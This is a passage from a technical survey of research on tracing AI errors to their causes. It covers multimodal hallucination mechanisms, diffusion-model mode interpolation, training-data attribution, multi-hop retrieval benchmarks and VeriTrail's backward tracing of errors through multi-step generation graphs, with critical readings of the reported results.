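| LLaVA 1.5 | 76.0% → 81.7% | 76.8% → 87.3% | 24% → 23% |
| InstructBLIP | 72.4% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 89.9% | 38% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% → 83.8% | 69.0% → 71.6% | 2.2% → 3.7% |

The models recognized more of the objects that were there, but they invented almost as many as before, and Qwen2.5-VL invented more. Results were better when the absent objects were simply common ones, with wrong "yes" answers falling from 16% to 12% for LLaVA and from 30% to 23% for InstructBLIP.

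On a benchmark with open-ended questions, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell from 64.6% to 45.8% when the method used 50 examples, but only to 50.0% when it used 100. More examples should give a better estimate of the directions, so a few points of the gain may be noise. The method seems to help older models, but this is weak evidence that shortcuts caused their errors, since many changes to a model's vectors could improve its answers.

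### Attention heads that follow a false premise

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, test one cause more directly. They use pairs of questions about the same picture, one neutral and one with a false premise, and look for the attention heads that make the difference. Their method, path patching, works like this:

1. The model receives the neutral question, and the researchers record the output of every attention head.
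2. They run the false-premise question, but replace one head's output with the recorded one.
3. They measure how much this lowers the advantage of the wrong answer:

importance = advantage(false premise) − advantage(false premise, head replaced)

4. They average this over 256 examples and repeat it for every head.

In the spatula example, the advantage with the leading question was 1.0. If replacing a head lowers it to 0.6, that head's importance is +0.4 and it contributes to the error. If replacing another head raises it to 1.3, that head's importance is −0.3 and it counteracts the error. The score is a kind of indirect effect, because it measures how much of the question's influence passes through one head. Unlike the fusion, a head is a definite part of the model that researchers can replace.

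Jiang and colleagues found both kinds of heads in five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly in the middle and deep layers. The total importance of the driving heads was on average 1.51 times that of the resisting heads. But importance was more concentrated among the resisting heads, where the top five accounted for 27.2% of the group's total, compared with 14.0% for the top five driving heads.

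The researchers then set the outputs of selected heads to zero while the models answered 500 new questions. The models followed false premises less often without the driving heads and more often without the resisting heads. Removing the same number of random heads made little difference, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the result.

The driving heads are also useful for other questions, so the team built a method called MACI that switches them off only when it detects a conflict. A small classifier reads the outputs of 40 resisting heads and estimates whether the question contradicts the picture. If it does, MACI sets between 30 and 64 driving heads to zero, depending on the model. The first three columns of figures show how often each model followed a false premise about an object:

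| Model | Unchanged | Driving heads always off | MACI | Neutral accuracy, unchanged | Neutral accuracy, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

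Switching off the same driving heads also reduced errors on questions with false premises about attributes and relations, by 3 to 32 percentage points. This suggests that the heads carry a general tendency to follow the question. That tendency helps when the premise is true, which may be why switching them off lowered accuracy on neutral questions by 4.7 points for InternVL3 and 6.5 for LLaVA.

The error rate counts only answers that follow the false premise, so a model that stops mentioning the knife but calls the spatula a fork would count as improved. An AI judge's average rating of answer quality fell slightly for four of the models and stayed the same for Qwen3-VL, so the models may have replaced some of the avoided errors with other poor answers.

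This is good evidence that false premises cause errors through particular heads, but it describes each model's average behavior. Tracing a single error this way would require a matching neutral question, the right answer and a separate run for each head, or 1,024 runs for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Asking the neutral question takes much less computation and shows whether the premise mattered, but not where in the model it took effect.

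### The balance between picture and text

A false premise is only one way for text to outweigh a picture. In a long image description, the model's own earlier words can do the same. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, measure the balance with a ratio for each layer:

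VTACR = average attention per image position / average attention per text position

The ratio tended to be lower for hallucinated words. To test whether this matters, they changed the two kinds of attention separately. More attention to the picture reduced hallucinations but shortened the descriptions, while more attention to the text did the opposite.

The measure of these effects shows only their direction. Each description scores +1 if the intervention reduced its hallucinations and −1 otherwise, so an average of 0.2 means that 60% of the descriptions improved. A description with no hallucinations to begin with can't improve, so it scores −1 even if the intervention did it no harm.

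Their causal graph also treats visual and textual attention as separate routes to the answer. But a head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the picture normally means less to the text. A low ratio can't show whether the model responded weakly to the picture or strongly to something in the text.

Yu and colleagues' system, Owl, changes both kinds of attention together. It computes the next word once with more weight on the picture and less on the text, and once the other way round. It then combines the two:

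score(word) = 1.2 · log p(word | picture favored) − 0.2 · log p(word | text favored)

The subtraction lowers the score of a word that is likely only when the text dominates. In the spatula photo, for example, "knife" might have a probability of 0.3 with the picture favored and 0.8 with the text favored, while "spatula" has 0.3 and 0.1. The words tie when the picture is favored, but "spatula" scores higher after the subtraction. Owl also adjusts the attention more strongly in layers where the ratio is low compared with its value for typical hallucinated words.

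With LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 47.4% to 26.2%. The share of mentioned objects that were absent also fell by half, from 16.4% to 8.1%, so the improvement isn't explained by the model having fewer chances to make an error in descriptions that were about 9% shorter. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Yu and colleagues report the best of 20 runs, and the three models they tested are old.

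### Sorting 200 hallucinations by cause

These interventions show that each cause can produce errors, but not how common each one is. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, inspected 200 hallucinations by hand. They attributed about 16% to perceptual bias, in which the model extracted too little evidence from the picture, and 20% to reasoning drift. The two occurred together in about 10%.

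These figures leave most of the cases unexplained. The unlabeled share is 54% if the 10% is separate from the other two groups, or 74% if it is already included in both. Language priors and false premises have no category, so they may account for many of these cases. Others could come from missing knowledge, ambiguous questions or mistakes in the reference answers.

The labels are also uncertain. Lu and colleagues define each type of error as the distance between the model's internal vectors and ideal ones. Nobody can observe the ideal vectors, so the labels depend on human judgement.

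One of their examples shows the difficulty. A picture contains an altered version of Ronald Reagan's speech at the Berlin Wall, in which he addresses Brezhnev instead of Gorbachev. The model is asked whether the text addresses Gorbachev. It reads Brezhnev's name correctly and repeats it several times, but concludes that the message is for Gorbachev.

Lu and colleagues classify this as reasoning drift, and the reasoning does contradict what the model read. But the error could also come from a false premise, because the question mentions Gorbachev, or from a language prior, because the famous speech was addressed to him. Asking "Whom does the text address?" would test whether the premise caused the error, and replacing the speech with an unfamiliar one would test whether the prior did.

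Lu and colleagues' method strengthens "perception" heads in early layers and "reasoning" heads in later ones. It improved accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, but it doesn't separate perception errors from reasoning errors well. On a set of illustrated mathematics questions, Kimi-VL's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 69.2% with only the perception heads strengthened, to 69.4% with only the reasoning heads, and to 69.8% with both. If the two groups had corrected different errors, the combined gain should have been larger. In all three models, some layers also count as both perception and reasoning layers.

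### Errors in generated images

When a model describes a photo, the photo can show that the description is wrong, but a generated image may have no source to check it against. If a user asks for a waving hand and gets one with six fingers, there is nothing about fingers in the prompt and no real hand to compare with the picture.

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as an image that could practically never occur in the distribution the training data came from. This definition covers a hand with an extra finger, but it doesn't match errors in general. A purple elephant may count as a hallucination and still be what the user wanted, while an ordinary dog is an error if the user asked for a cat.

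A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, it estimates the score, which is the direction in which the image would become more probable most quickly:

score(x) = ∇ log q(x)

where q is the probability density of the data. Training data often forms clusters, or modes, with almost nothing between them. Aithal and colleagues studied this with single numbers instead of images, using clusters at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value just below 1.5 should move down to 1, and a value just above it should move up to 2. By the formula, the score is about −189 at 1.49 and +189 at 1.51.

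A neural network has trouble learning such a sudden jump and produces a smoother curve. Near 1.5, the estimated score is too weak to push a value into either cluster, so the model sometimes returns a number from the gap. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation. The error became rarer when they used more training data or moved the clusters further apart, and it disappeared when they replaced the network's estimate with the exact score. Since that replacement changed only the score, it is strong evidence that the smoothed estimate caused the error in this simple case.

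They also trained a model on drawings that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the generated drawings had two of the same shape. Here the interpolation seems to happen in the model's internal vectors, because the vectors for drawings with two squares lay between those for drawings with a square at the top and those for drawings with a square at the bottom.

The evidence is weaker for hands. A model trained on 5,000 clear photos of hands also produced extra and missing fingers, so the two common explanations, poor photos and hidden fingers, are unlikely to be the only causes. Interpolation is a plausible explanation, but Aithal and colleagues had no exact score to substitute, so they didn't test it directly.

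Their theory also suggests a warning sign. Near a jump in the score, the model's prediction of the final image should keep changing in the late steps, so they measure its variance:

Hal(x) = average over steps t of (x̂₀(t) − mean x̂₀)²

where x̂₀(t) is the final image that the model predicts at step t. For the single numbers, a cut-off on this variance removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept 98% of the valid results. For hands, it removed 80% and kept 81%. The test had 88 hands with five fingers and 40 with too many or too few, so about a third of the images it flagged would have been fine.

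### Tracing a generated image to training examples

An image generator's training data is the closest thing it has to a source, so another approach is to look for the training images that caused an error. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) defines a set of training images as influential if a model trained from scratch without them can't reproduce the generated image. This is ablation applied to training data, but retraining a model without each possible set would take too much computation.

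The paper reverses the problem. It makes the model unlearn the generated image and then checks which training images the model has forgotten. Simply raising the model's error on the generated image would also destroy unrelated abilities, so the method uses a weighted update:

θ′ = θ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ ∇L(g, θ)

influence(z) = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ)

Here g is the generated image, z is a training image, L is the model's error on an image, θ is the set of model parameters, N is the number of training images, and α sets the step size. F is the Fisher information matrix, which limits changes to parameters that matter for other images.

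For a small step, the influence is approximately

(α/N) · ∇L(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(g)

Swapping z and g gives the same value, so to a first approximation, unlearning the generated image and checking a training image is equivalent to unlearning the training image and checking the generated one. This replaces 100,000 unlearning runs with one.

The method still has to measure the error on every training image. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved version takes two hours per generated image with 100,000 training images. This analysis would cost far more than the 5 to 10 cents that image services usually charge to make a picture.

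Wang and colleagues therefore trained a faster substitute. They generated 5,000 images and used the slow method to rank 10,000 similar training images for each. They trained an embedding model on these rankings to place each generated image close to the training images ranked highly for it. With this model, finding influential images is an ordinary similarity search that takes a few seconds.

To check attributions, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked images, retrained the model and measured how much the generated image changed. This tests influence directly, but it was practical only for a model with about 100,000 training images. For Stable Diffusion, a much larger generator, they tested only how well the fast method predicts the slow method's rankings, so an error in the slow method would go unnoticed.

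The training procedure also assumes that influential images look like the generated one or have similar captions, so it ranks only the nearest neighbors and treats all other images as unimportant. This assumption is probably reasonable for style or subject matter, but the procedure could miss an image that affects the result in a less obvious way.

Even perfect attribution might not help much with an extra finger. If the sixth finger comes from interpolation, the most influential training images would probably show normal hands in different poses. Aithal and colleagues found that more training data made interpolation rarer, so missing images may be part of the cause. Attribution can't identify those, because it only ranks images the model was trained on.

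## Retrieving several documents that depend on one another

The photo caption about an architect from Oslo would be hard to check even if it named the building, as in "The architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in Oslo." This is false because Jørn Utzon, who designed the building, was born in Copenhagen. But the claim doesn't mention Utzon, so the page with his birthplace shares few words with it. A similarity search is more likely to return pages about the building, Oslo or Oslo's own opera house.

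A page about the building names Utzon, and a page about him gives his birthplace. Utzon is a bridge entity, meaning a person, place or thing that links two hops and often goes unnamed in the claim. The two pages form an evidence chain, an ordered set of evidence whose parts settle a claim only together.

If a system picks the wrong bridge entity, every later search goes wrong too. The Australian architect Peter Hall took over the project after Utzon resigned, so a page about the building may name him too. A system that looked up Hall's birthplace would find accurate pages about the wrong man. Hall wasn't born in Oslo either, so the system would correctly call the claim false, but its evidence would be irrelevant.

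In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 about the castle in the city where the performer of the album *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. The performer is Jane Siberry, who comes from Toronto, so the answer is Casa Loma. Without a search, GPT-3 wrongly named the band The The as the performer, which led it to give London as the birthplace and the Tower of London as the answer.

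### The odds of finding every link

Suppose a search for one link returns five texts, each with an independent 0.3 probability of matching it. The probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.832. If a claim has three links and the system finds each at that rate, it finds all three with probability 0.832³ ≈ 0.58. Under a measure that requires only one match overall, like HART's, the search would count as successful more than 99% of the time.

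Independence is a poor assumption here because all five texts come from one query, and a bad query tends to spoil all of them. In the extreme case, where either all five match or none do, the probability of a match is 0.3.

The links also depend on one another, because the search for Utzon's birthplace needs his name. The correct formula for three links is

P(all three) = P(first) · P(second | first) · P(third | first and second)

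Suppose the first search succeeds with probability 0.83. The second succeeds with probability 0.83 if it has the right name, but only 0.10 if it doesn't. The second search's overall success rate is then 0.83 · 0.83 + 0.17 · 0.10 ≈ 0.71. The system finds both links with probability 0.83 · 0.83 ≈ 0.69, but multiplying the two overall rates gives only 0.59. Because the second search is more likely to succeed when the first does, measuring each search separately can't show how often a system finds a whole chain.

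Park, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *DocHop-QA*, measured complete retrieval directly. Their benchmark has 11,379 questions about biomedical papers, with an average of 4.63 hops per question. In this table, snippet recall is the share of necessary text snippets that a search finds, and complete recall is the share of questions for which it finds all of them:

| Retriever | Snippet recall, top 5 | Complete recall, top 5 | Snippet recall, top 10 | Complete recall, top 10 |
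|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF + BERT | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| BM25 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| GTR-large | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

If GTR-large found each snippet independently, its complete recall at five would be about 0.76^4.63 ≈ 0.28. The actual figure is 0.39, so the hits seem to cluster, although variation in the number of snippets per question would also raise the figure.

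Some questions may need more than five snippets, so complete recall at five would be impossible for them. But even with ten results, the best retriever missed some of the evidence for more than half of the questions. The labels also aren't fully reliable, since a model judge gave the evidence one of the top two of four completeness ratings for only about 76% of the questions.

About three-quarters of the questions require related passages that a system can find in any order, such as two studies to compare. The results are therefore good evidence that finding all the relevant passages is hard, but they provide less evidence about chains in which one search depends on another.

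Missing evidence seems to make the answers worse. On 50 questions, answers were scored by how much their wording matched a reference answer. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 28.2 when given GTR's top five snippets and 48.5 when given the benchmark's own evidence. People with access to the full documents scored 58.6.

### Alternating between searching and reasoning

The obvious solution is to search again after learning something. Khot and colleagues' method, IRCoT, does this with an ordinary language model and no extra training:

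1. It searches with the question and collects a few paragraphs.
2. The language model reads the question, the paragraphs and its reasoning so far, then writes one more sentence of reasoning.
3. That sentence becomes the next query, and the system adds the results to its collection.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until a sentence contains "answer is" or it has taken eight steps. The collection can hold up to 15 paragraphs.
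5. The model answers the question in a separate pass, using the collected paragraphs.

In the opera house example, the first search might find a page about the building. The model then writes "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House", and searching with that sentence finds his biography.

On four sets of questions, IRCoT with GPT-3 found 11.3 to 22.6 percentage points more of the necessary paragraphs than a single search with the same limit of 15 paragraphs. These recall figures are averages over paragraphs, so they don't measure how often IRCoT found a complete chain. Answer scores rose by 7.1 to 13.2 points on three of the sets but didn't improve on the fourth, perhaps because GPT-3 could already produce the relevant facts without retrieval.

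The reasoning also became more accurate. Khot and colleagues checked 40 answers from each question set by hand and counted those with at least one false statement. Compared with a single search, IRCoT halved the number of such answers on HotpotQA, a widely used set of multi-hop questions, and cut it by 40% on a similar set called 2WikiMultihopQA.

IRCoT's main weakness is that it uses each sentence as a query without checking it first. If the model wrongly writes that Peter Hall designed the building, the next search retrieves paragraphs about Hall, and they stay in the collection. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) adds a check after each hop. When a hop fails, the system keeps the hops that passed and replans only the rest. It also rejects a bridge entity as the final answer, such as "Jørn Utzon" in reply to a question about a birthplace. But the checker is also a language model, so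 it could still accept the wrong architect.

### Searching for a sequence of passages

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, follow a chain without writing out any reasoning. An encoder reads the question together with the passages found so far and turns them into the next query vector. The probability of a sequence of passages is

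P(p₁, …, pₙ | q) = Π_t P(p_t | q, p₁, …, p_{t−1})

P(p_t | q, p₁, …, p_{t−1}) = exp(p_t · q_t) / Σ_p exp(p · q_t)

where q is the question, q_t is the query vector at step t, and the p in each dot product is the vector of a passage. The sum covers every passage in the collection.

The system keeps several sequences of pages at each step, a method called beam search. Suppose the first search gives the page about Oslo's opera house a probability of 0.5 and the page about Sydney's 0.4. The best second page has a probability of 0.2 after the Oslo page and 0.6 after the Sydney page. Multiplying these gives 0.10 for the Oslo sequence and 0.24 for the Sydney sequence, so the Sydney sequence ranks higher. A system that kept only the top page after the first search would have discarded the Sydney page.

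For 65.9% of HotpotQA questions, the first two results were exactly the two passages needed, compared with 25.2% for a version that searched only once. A second model that reordered the sequences raised this to 81.2%. When Xiong and colleagues trained the system without the order of the passages, the figure dropped to 17.6%, worse than searching once.

They also tested claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For 1,059 of these claims, the evidence came from more than one document. Replacing only the retrieval part of an existing fact-checking system raised the share of correct verdicts from 51.0% to 72.1%. But the share with both a correct verdict and the correct evidence rose only from 6.2% to 16.2%. More than half of the claims therefore got the right verdict without the annotated evidence. Some may have had other valid evidence, but a correct verdict alone is not a reliable sign that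 a system has traced the claim.

### Verifying a claim over a graph

A fact-checking system also has to combine the passages it finds. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, do this with a graph that grows as evidence arrives. Their system is called SR-MFV:

1. It builds a graph whose nodes are the words of the claim and of the evidence found so far. Edges connect neighboring words and words that occur in more than one sentence.
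2. A neural network passes information along the edges and combines the nodes into a query vector. The system adds the sentence closest to that vector and repeats the process.
3. For verification, it builds one graph from the claim and the first sentence, another from the claim and the first two sentences, and so on. These graphs also link different mentions of the same thing, along with pairs of words that the model has learned to connect.
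4. It turns each graph into a vector, computes a weighted average of the vectors and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim.

Zheng and colleagues tested SR-MFV on HoVer, a set of more than 26,000 claims that need evidence from several Wikipedia pages. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, with the strongest earlier system of each type and two simplified versions of SR-MFV:

| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
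|---|---|---|---|
| EvidenceNet (one-hop) | 73.95% | 73.23% | 72.46% |
| SAGP (multi-hop) | 77.90% | 76.78% | 76.01% |
| SR-MFV | 79.05% | 77.93% | 78.36% |
| SR-MFV, one search for all evidence | 78.36% | 76.98% | 77.36% |
| SR-MFV, one graph of all evidence | 78.57% | 77.25% | 77.68% |

The full system does best, but replacing its repeated searches with a single one lowers its score by at most one percentage point. Either a single search finds most of the evidence HoVer requires, or the classifier can often guess the verdict without that evidence. Zheng and colleagues don't report retrieval scores for the simplified version, so it is hard to tell which. The full system retrieves evidence only slightly better than earlier systems do, with an F1 of 81.1 on four-hop claims compared with 80.2 for the next best.

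Accuracy was highest when the maximum number of searches matched the number of hops in HoVer's annotations. Someone checking a new claim wouldn't know that number in advance.

### Answering without following the chain

Researchers had already found that systems could do well on HotpotQA without following its chains of evidence. The dataset has 113,000 questions, and its standard test mixes the two passages needed for each question with eight irrelevant ones, called distractors. According to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), about 80% of the questions depend on a bridge entity. The rest compare two things, which the question usually names.

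Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reads each passage separately and so can't connect two of them. It scored an F1 of 67.1, close to the best score at the time, 69.8. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain reserve in the Congo protects. A reader is supposed to learn from one passage that the animal is the bonobo and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten passages is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without the passage about the reserve.

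People could also take shortcuts. When Min and colleagues withheld one of the two necessary passages for 200 bridge questions, people's F1 fell only from 87.4 to 82.1. The team then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that just 27 required both hops. Another 35 had distractors that were too easy to rule out, and 26 contained enough redundant information to be answered from part of the question. Eight needed only one hop in the first place, and four had faulty answers.

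Shortcuts are much less useful when the system has to find the passages itself. The same model's F1 was 38.4 when it had all of Wikipedia to search. A search based on the question failed to retrieve the bonobo passage, because the question doesn't contain the word "bonobo". With 500 retrieved passages, the F1 was still only 39.1, but it rose to 53.1 when Min and colleagues added the two necessary passages.

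### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

Suppose a model answers each of k steps correctly with probability p. If the steps are independent, it gets all of them right with probability p^k. With p = 0.8 and three steps, this is 0.51. A model that can guess the last step correctly with probability 0.6, without the earlier ones, would do better by skipping the chain.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, designed a dataset to keep r below p^k:

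1. They collected single-hop questions from five existing datasets.
2. They paired two questions when the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
3. They hid the linking name in the second question and asked trained models to answer it anyway. If the models did well, the team discarded the pair. They also discarded a pair if models could answer the first question without any passage.
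4. They joined the remaining pairs into chains and branching structures with two to four hops. Human writers turned each into a single question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
5. They gave each question 20 passages. The distractors were passages that answered other single-hop questions, which made them harder to recognize as irrelevant.

The condition for a two-hop question is

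M(q₂ with a₁ hidden; C) ≠ a₂ and M(q₁; no passages) ≠ a₁

where M is the model's answer, q₁ and q₂ are the two questions, a₁ and a₂ are their correct answers, and C is the set of passages.

The filter worked well. A model that could use only one passage scored 32.0 on MuSiQue and 64.8 on HotpotQA with the same amount of training data. On a version of MuSiQue built without the filter, it scored 59.2.

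A system that answered the questions step by step had an F1 score of 57.9 with two hops, 47.9 with three and 28.1 with four. If F1 were a probability, the two-hop score would imply about a 0.76 chance of getting each hop right. That would predict scores of about 44 for three hops and 34 for four, roughly matching the actual results. A different model, which read all the passages at once, scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. A model that followed each link should do worse on longer chains, so this one may still have been using shortcuts.

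The filter is limited by the models it relies on. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the hidden-name test with models trained on the finished dataset, 21% of the final steps failed. Newer models may also have memorized many of the answers during training, so they could answer without using the passages. *ConRAG* (2026) still uses MuSiQue, so this concern also applies to current results.

### Missing links

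If a system finds that Utzon designed the opera house but can't find his birthplace, the most useful result is the fact it found and a note that the birthplace is missing. A search that always returns the closest text might return a page about Oslo instead.

A second version of MuSiQue tests whether models can detect such gaps. Each question appears once with all its evidence and once without the evidence for one step. A model must identify which version is complete and answer that one, and it earns no points for the pair if it misjudges either version. The best model's score fell from 52.3 on the ordinary version to 34.8, while the score of the model restricted to one passage fell from 35.7 to 2.3. These models are several years old, but the test is still useful for finding systems that guess when evidence is missing.

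Whether a gap matters depends on the claim. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that Albert Fert shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics with a German physicist for discovering giant magnetoresistance, which later contributed to modern hard drives. Supporting this claim requires evidence for every part. But if the other winner hadn't been German, evidence of that alone would refute it, without a check of the part about hard drives. The opera house claim is different because the only thing to check is a birthplace, and finding it requires the architect's name.

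### Alternative chains

A single biography of Utzon might mention both his birthplace and the opera house, which would be enough to settle the claim. A benchmark that expects two particular pages would still count retrieving that biography as a failure. Xiong and colleagues inspected 50 apparent errors on HotpotQA's bridge questions and found that in half of them the system had retrieved a different but valid pair of passages. They estimate that the system's true accuracy on these questions was about 90%.

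A fairer measure would give credit for retrieving any complete chain. It would still have to score each chain as a whole, because half of one chain and half of another may not establish anything.

### True links that don't connect

A conclusion can be false even when every page in the chain is accurate, for example because two pages use the same name for different things. When Trivedi and colleagues paired questions, they used three automatic checks to make sure the linking name meant the same thing in both, but human workers still rejected about 8% of the pairs. If a system made this mistake 8% of the time, independently at each link, a four-hop chain with three links would contain at least one bad link about 22% of the time (1 − 0.92³).

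A model can also draw the wrong inference from accurate documents. *ConRAG* describes questions in 2WikiMultihopQA that rely on logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. Suppose one page names Berta as Anna's mother, and another names Carl as Berta's father. A model might conclude that Carl is Anna's paternal grandfather, although he is her maternal grandfather. Retrieval would still score perfectly because both pages are relevant and true.

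Detecting this requires a separate check of whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. MuRGAT also omits this check for video. SR-MFV links related words, but those links don't show that one statement implies another.

### What ProvenAI measured

Even a complete and valid chain may not be what the model relied on. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) set out to measure answers, citations and influence separately on the same multi-hop questions. Their system searched for ten passages per question, and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote an answer with up to two citations.

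On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, the model answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations had an average F1 of 71.6% against the titles of the two necessary pages. Faizan and Alharthi conclude that the model often found the right evidence but still answered incorrectly. This probably happens, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an answer is either right or wrong while citations can get partial credit. Citing one correct page and nothing else scores 67%, so the average is consistent with anywhere from about 15% to about 72% of answers citing both pages.

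The citation score also compares only page titles, so it doesn't show whether the cited passage supports the answer or whether the model connected the two pages correctly.

Faizan and Alharthi didn't measure influence on the full set because of the extra computation. They report one example, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the right two pages. The researchers then removed each of the ten passages in turn, generated a new answer and scored the change:

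influence = 0.8 · (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 · (change in the citations)

Both changes run from 0 to 1. By this measure, one cited passage had little influence, while seven uncited passages had a lot.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The average influence was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so the lowest of the ten scores must have been at least about 0.65. The cut-off for each question is normally the median of its own scores, so a passage can count as having little influence just because others scored slightly higher. Removing almost any passage changed most of the wording or citations, but this may reflect unstable phrasing more than reliance on all ten passages.

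The example also isn't a chain, because the question names both directors and a system can look them up in either order. ProvenAI usefully separates citations from influence, but it hasn't yet been applied to a question with a hidden bridge entity, where removing the first page should make the second much harder to use.

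## Tracing an error back through earlier steps of the work

Many AI systems rely on text they wrote themselves, as well as on pages that already existed, like those in an evidence chain about Jørn Utzon. To summarize a novel, a model may summarize each section, then summarize the summaries until only one is left. An agent (a model that can use tools such as a booking system) may copy a flight number from one of its earlier messages into a new request.

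An early mistake can spread to every later step. Each step may be faithful to the one before it, so the final output can look well supported to anyone who checks it only against the latest notes. Finding where the mistake entered requires a record of what each step received and produced.

### Drawing the steps as a graph

One way to keep this record is with a directed acyclic graph, a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. Following the arrows from any node never leads back to it. Metropolitansky and Larson use such graphs in VeriTrail. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow from A to C means that A was part of the input when the model wrote C.

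The made-up news item about TechCorp's revenue can serve as an example with five nodes:

| Node | Stage | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Article: TechCorp's revenue of $2.1 billion missed expectations |
| B | 1 | Article: TechCorp will open a factory in Ohio |
| C | 2 | Notes on A: revenue of $2.1 billion beat expectations |
| D | 2 | Notes on B: new factory in Ohio |
| E | 3 | Summary: TechCorp beat expectations and will open a factory in Ohio |

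The arrows are A→C, B→D, C→E and D→E. The mistake about expectations is already in C.

Comparing the final output with each earlier text separately can miss support for a claim that depends on several texts at once. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One note might mention the first acquisition, another the second, and a third the healthcare strategy. Only the three notes together support the whole claim. Checking every text separately can also cost too much, because one process they studied produced over 100,000 intermediate texts.

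### How VeriTrail works backward

VeriTrail starts at the final output and moves toward the source documents:

1. A separate tool splits the final output into claims that make sense on their own. VeriTrail checks each claim separately.
2. It takes the texts that fed directly into the final output and numbers their sentences. A language model returns the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. It also summarizes what they say.
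3. A language model reads this evidence and gives a verdict of "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If there is no evidence, the verdict is "not fully supported".
4. VeriTrail moves back one step. After a "fully supported" or "inconclusive" verdict, it checks only the inputs of the texts that provided evidence. After a "not fully supported" verdict, it checks the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case the model overlooked something.
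5. It stops when it has no new texts to check, or after q "not fully supported" verdicts in a row. The user chooses q.

VeriTrail prevents invented quotes by discarding any sentence number that doesn't match a real sentence and looking up the text for the rest. However, the verdict on an intermediate text depends on the model's summary of the selected sentences, and that summary could contain an error. The summary is used because a sentence like "He served as its CEO" is unclear out of context. For source documents, the model reads the original passage instead.

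In the TechCorp example, VeriTrail first compares the claim about expectations with C and D. C supports it, so the first verdict is "fully supported". VeriTrail then checks A, the input for C. A contradicts the claim, so the final verdict is "not fully supported".

To find where the error entered, VeriTrail looks for the last round n in which the claim was still fully supported:

error stages = { stage(v) : v provided evidence in round n, and v is not a source document }

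Here n is 1 and the evidence came from C, so the error entered at stage 2, in the notes. If the notes had been correct and only the summary had been wrong, the first verdict would have been "not fully supported". With q set to 1, VeriTrail would have stopped there and identified the final output as the error stage.

VeriTrail can name more than one stage if the evidence in round n came from several. It can't name any stage if the claim never received a "fully supported" verdict and at least one round was inconclusive.

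A real example from GraphRAG shows the limits of naming the stage where an error arose. GraphRAG extracts people, things and relationships from documents, writes reports on groups of them, drafts partial answers from the reports and combines these into a final answer. In an article about VeriTrail, Metropolitansky and Larson check a claim from one final answer, that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to sluggish car sales in China. The partial answer said only that such problems "may" contribute, and the evidence selected from the reports said only that they influence China's electric vehicle market. Neither supported the claim, so VeriTrail placed the error in the final answer.

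This is reasonable because the final answer dropped the word "may". But the partial answer already linked batteries to car sales, and the evidence selected from the reports didn't support that link. The claim seems to have become stronger in two steps, so naming only the last one leaves out the first.

### VeriTrail's accuracy and cost

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two datasets. FABLES+ has 734 claims from summaries of 22 novels, and its graphs average about 71 nodes. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from GraphRAG's answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles, and its graphs average 114,368 nodes. The sources did not fully support 14% of the claims about novels and 26% of those about news.

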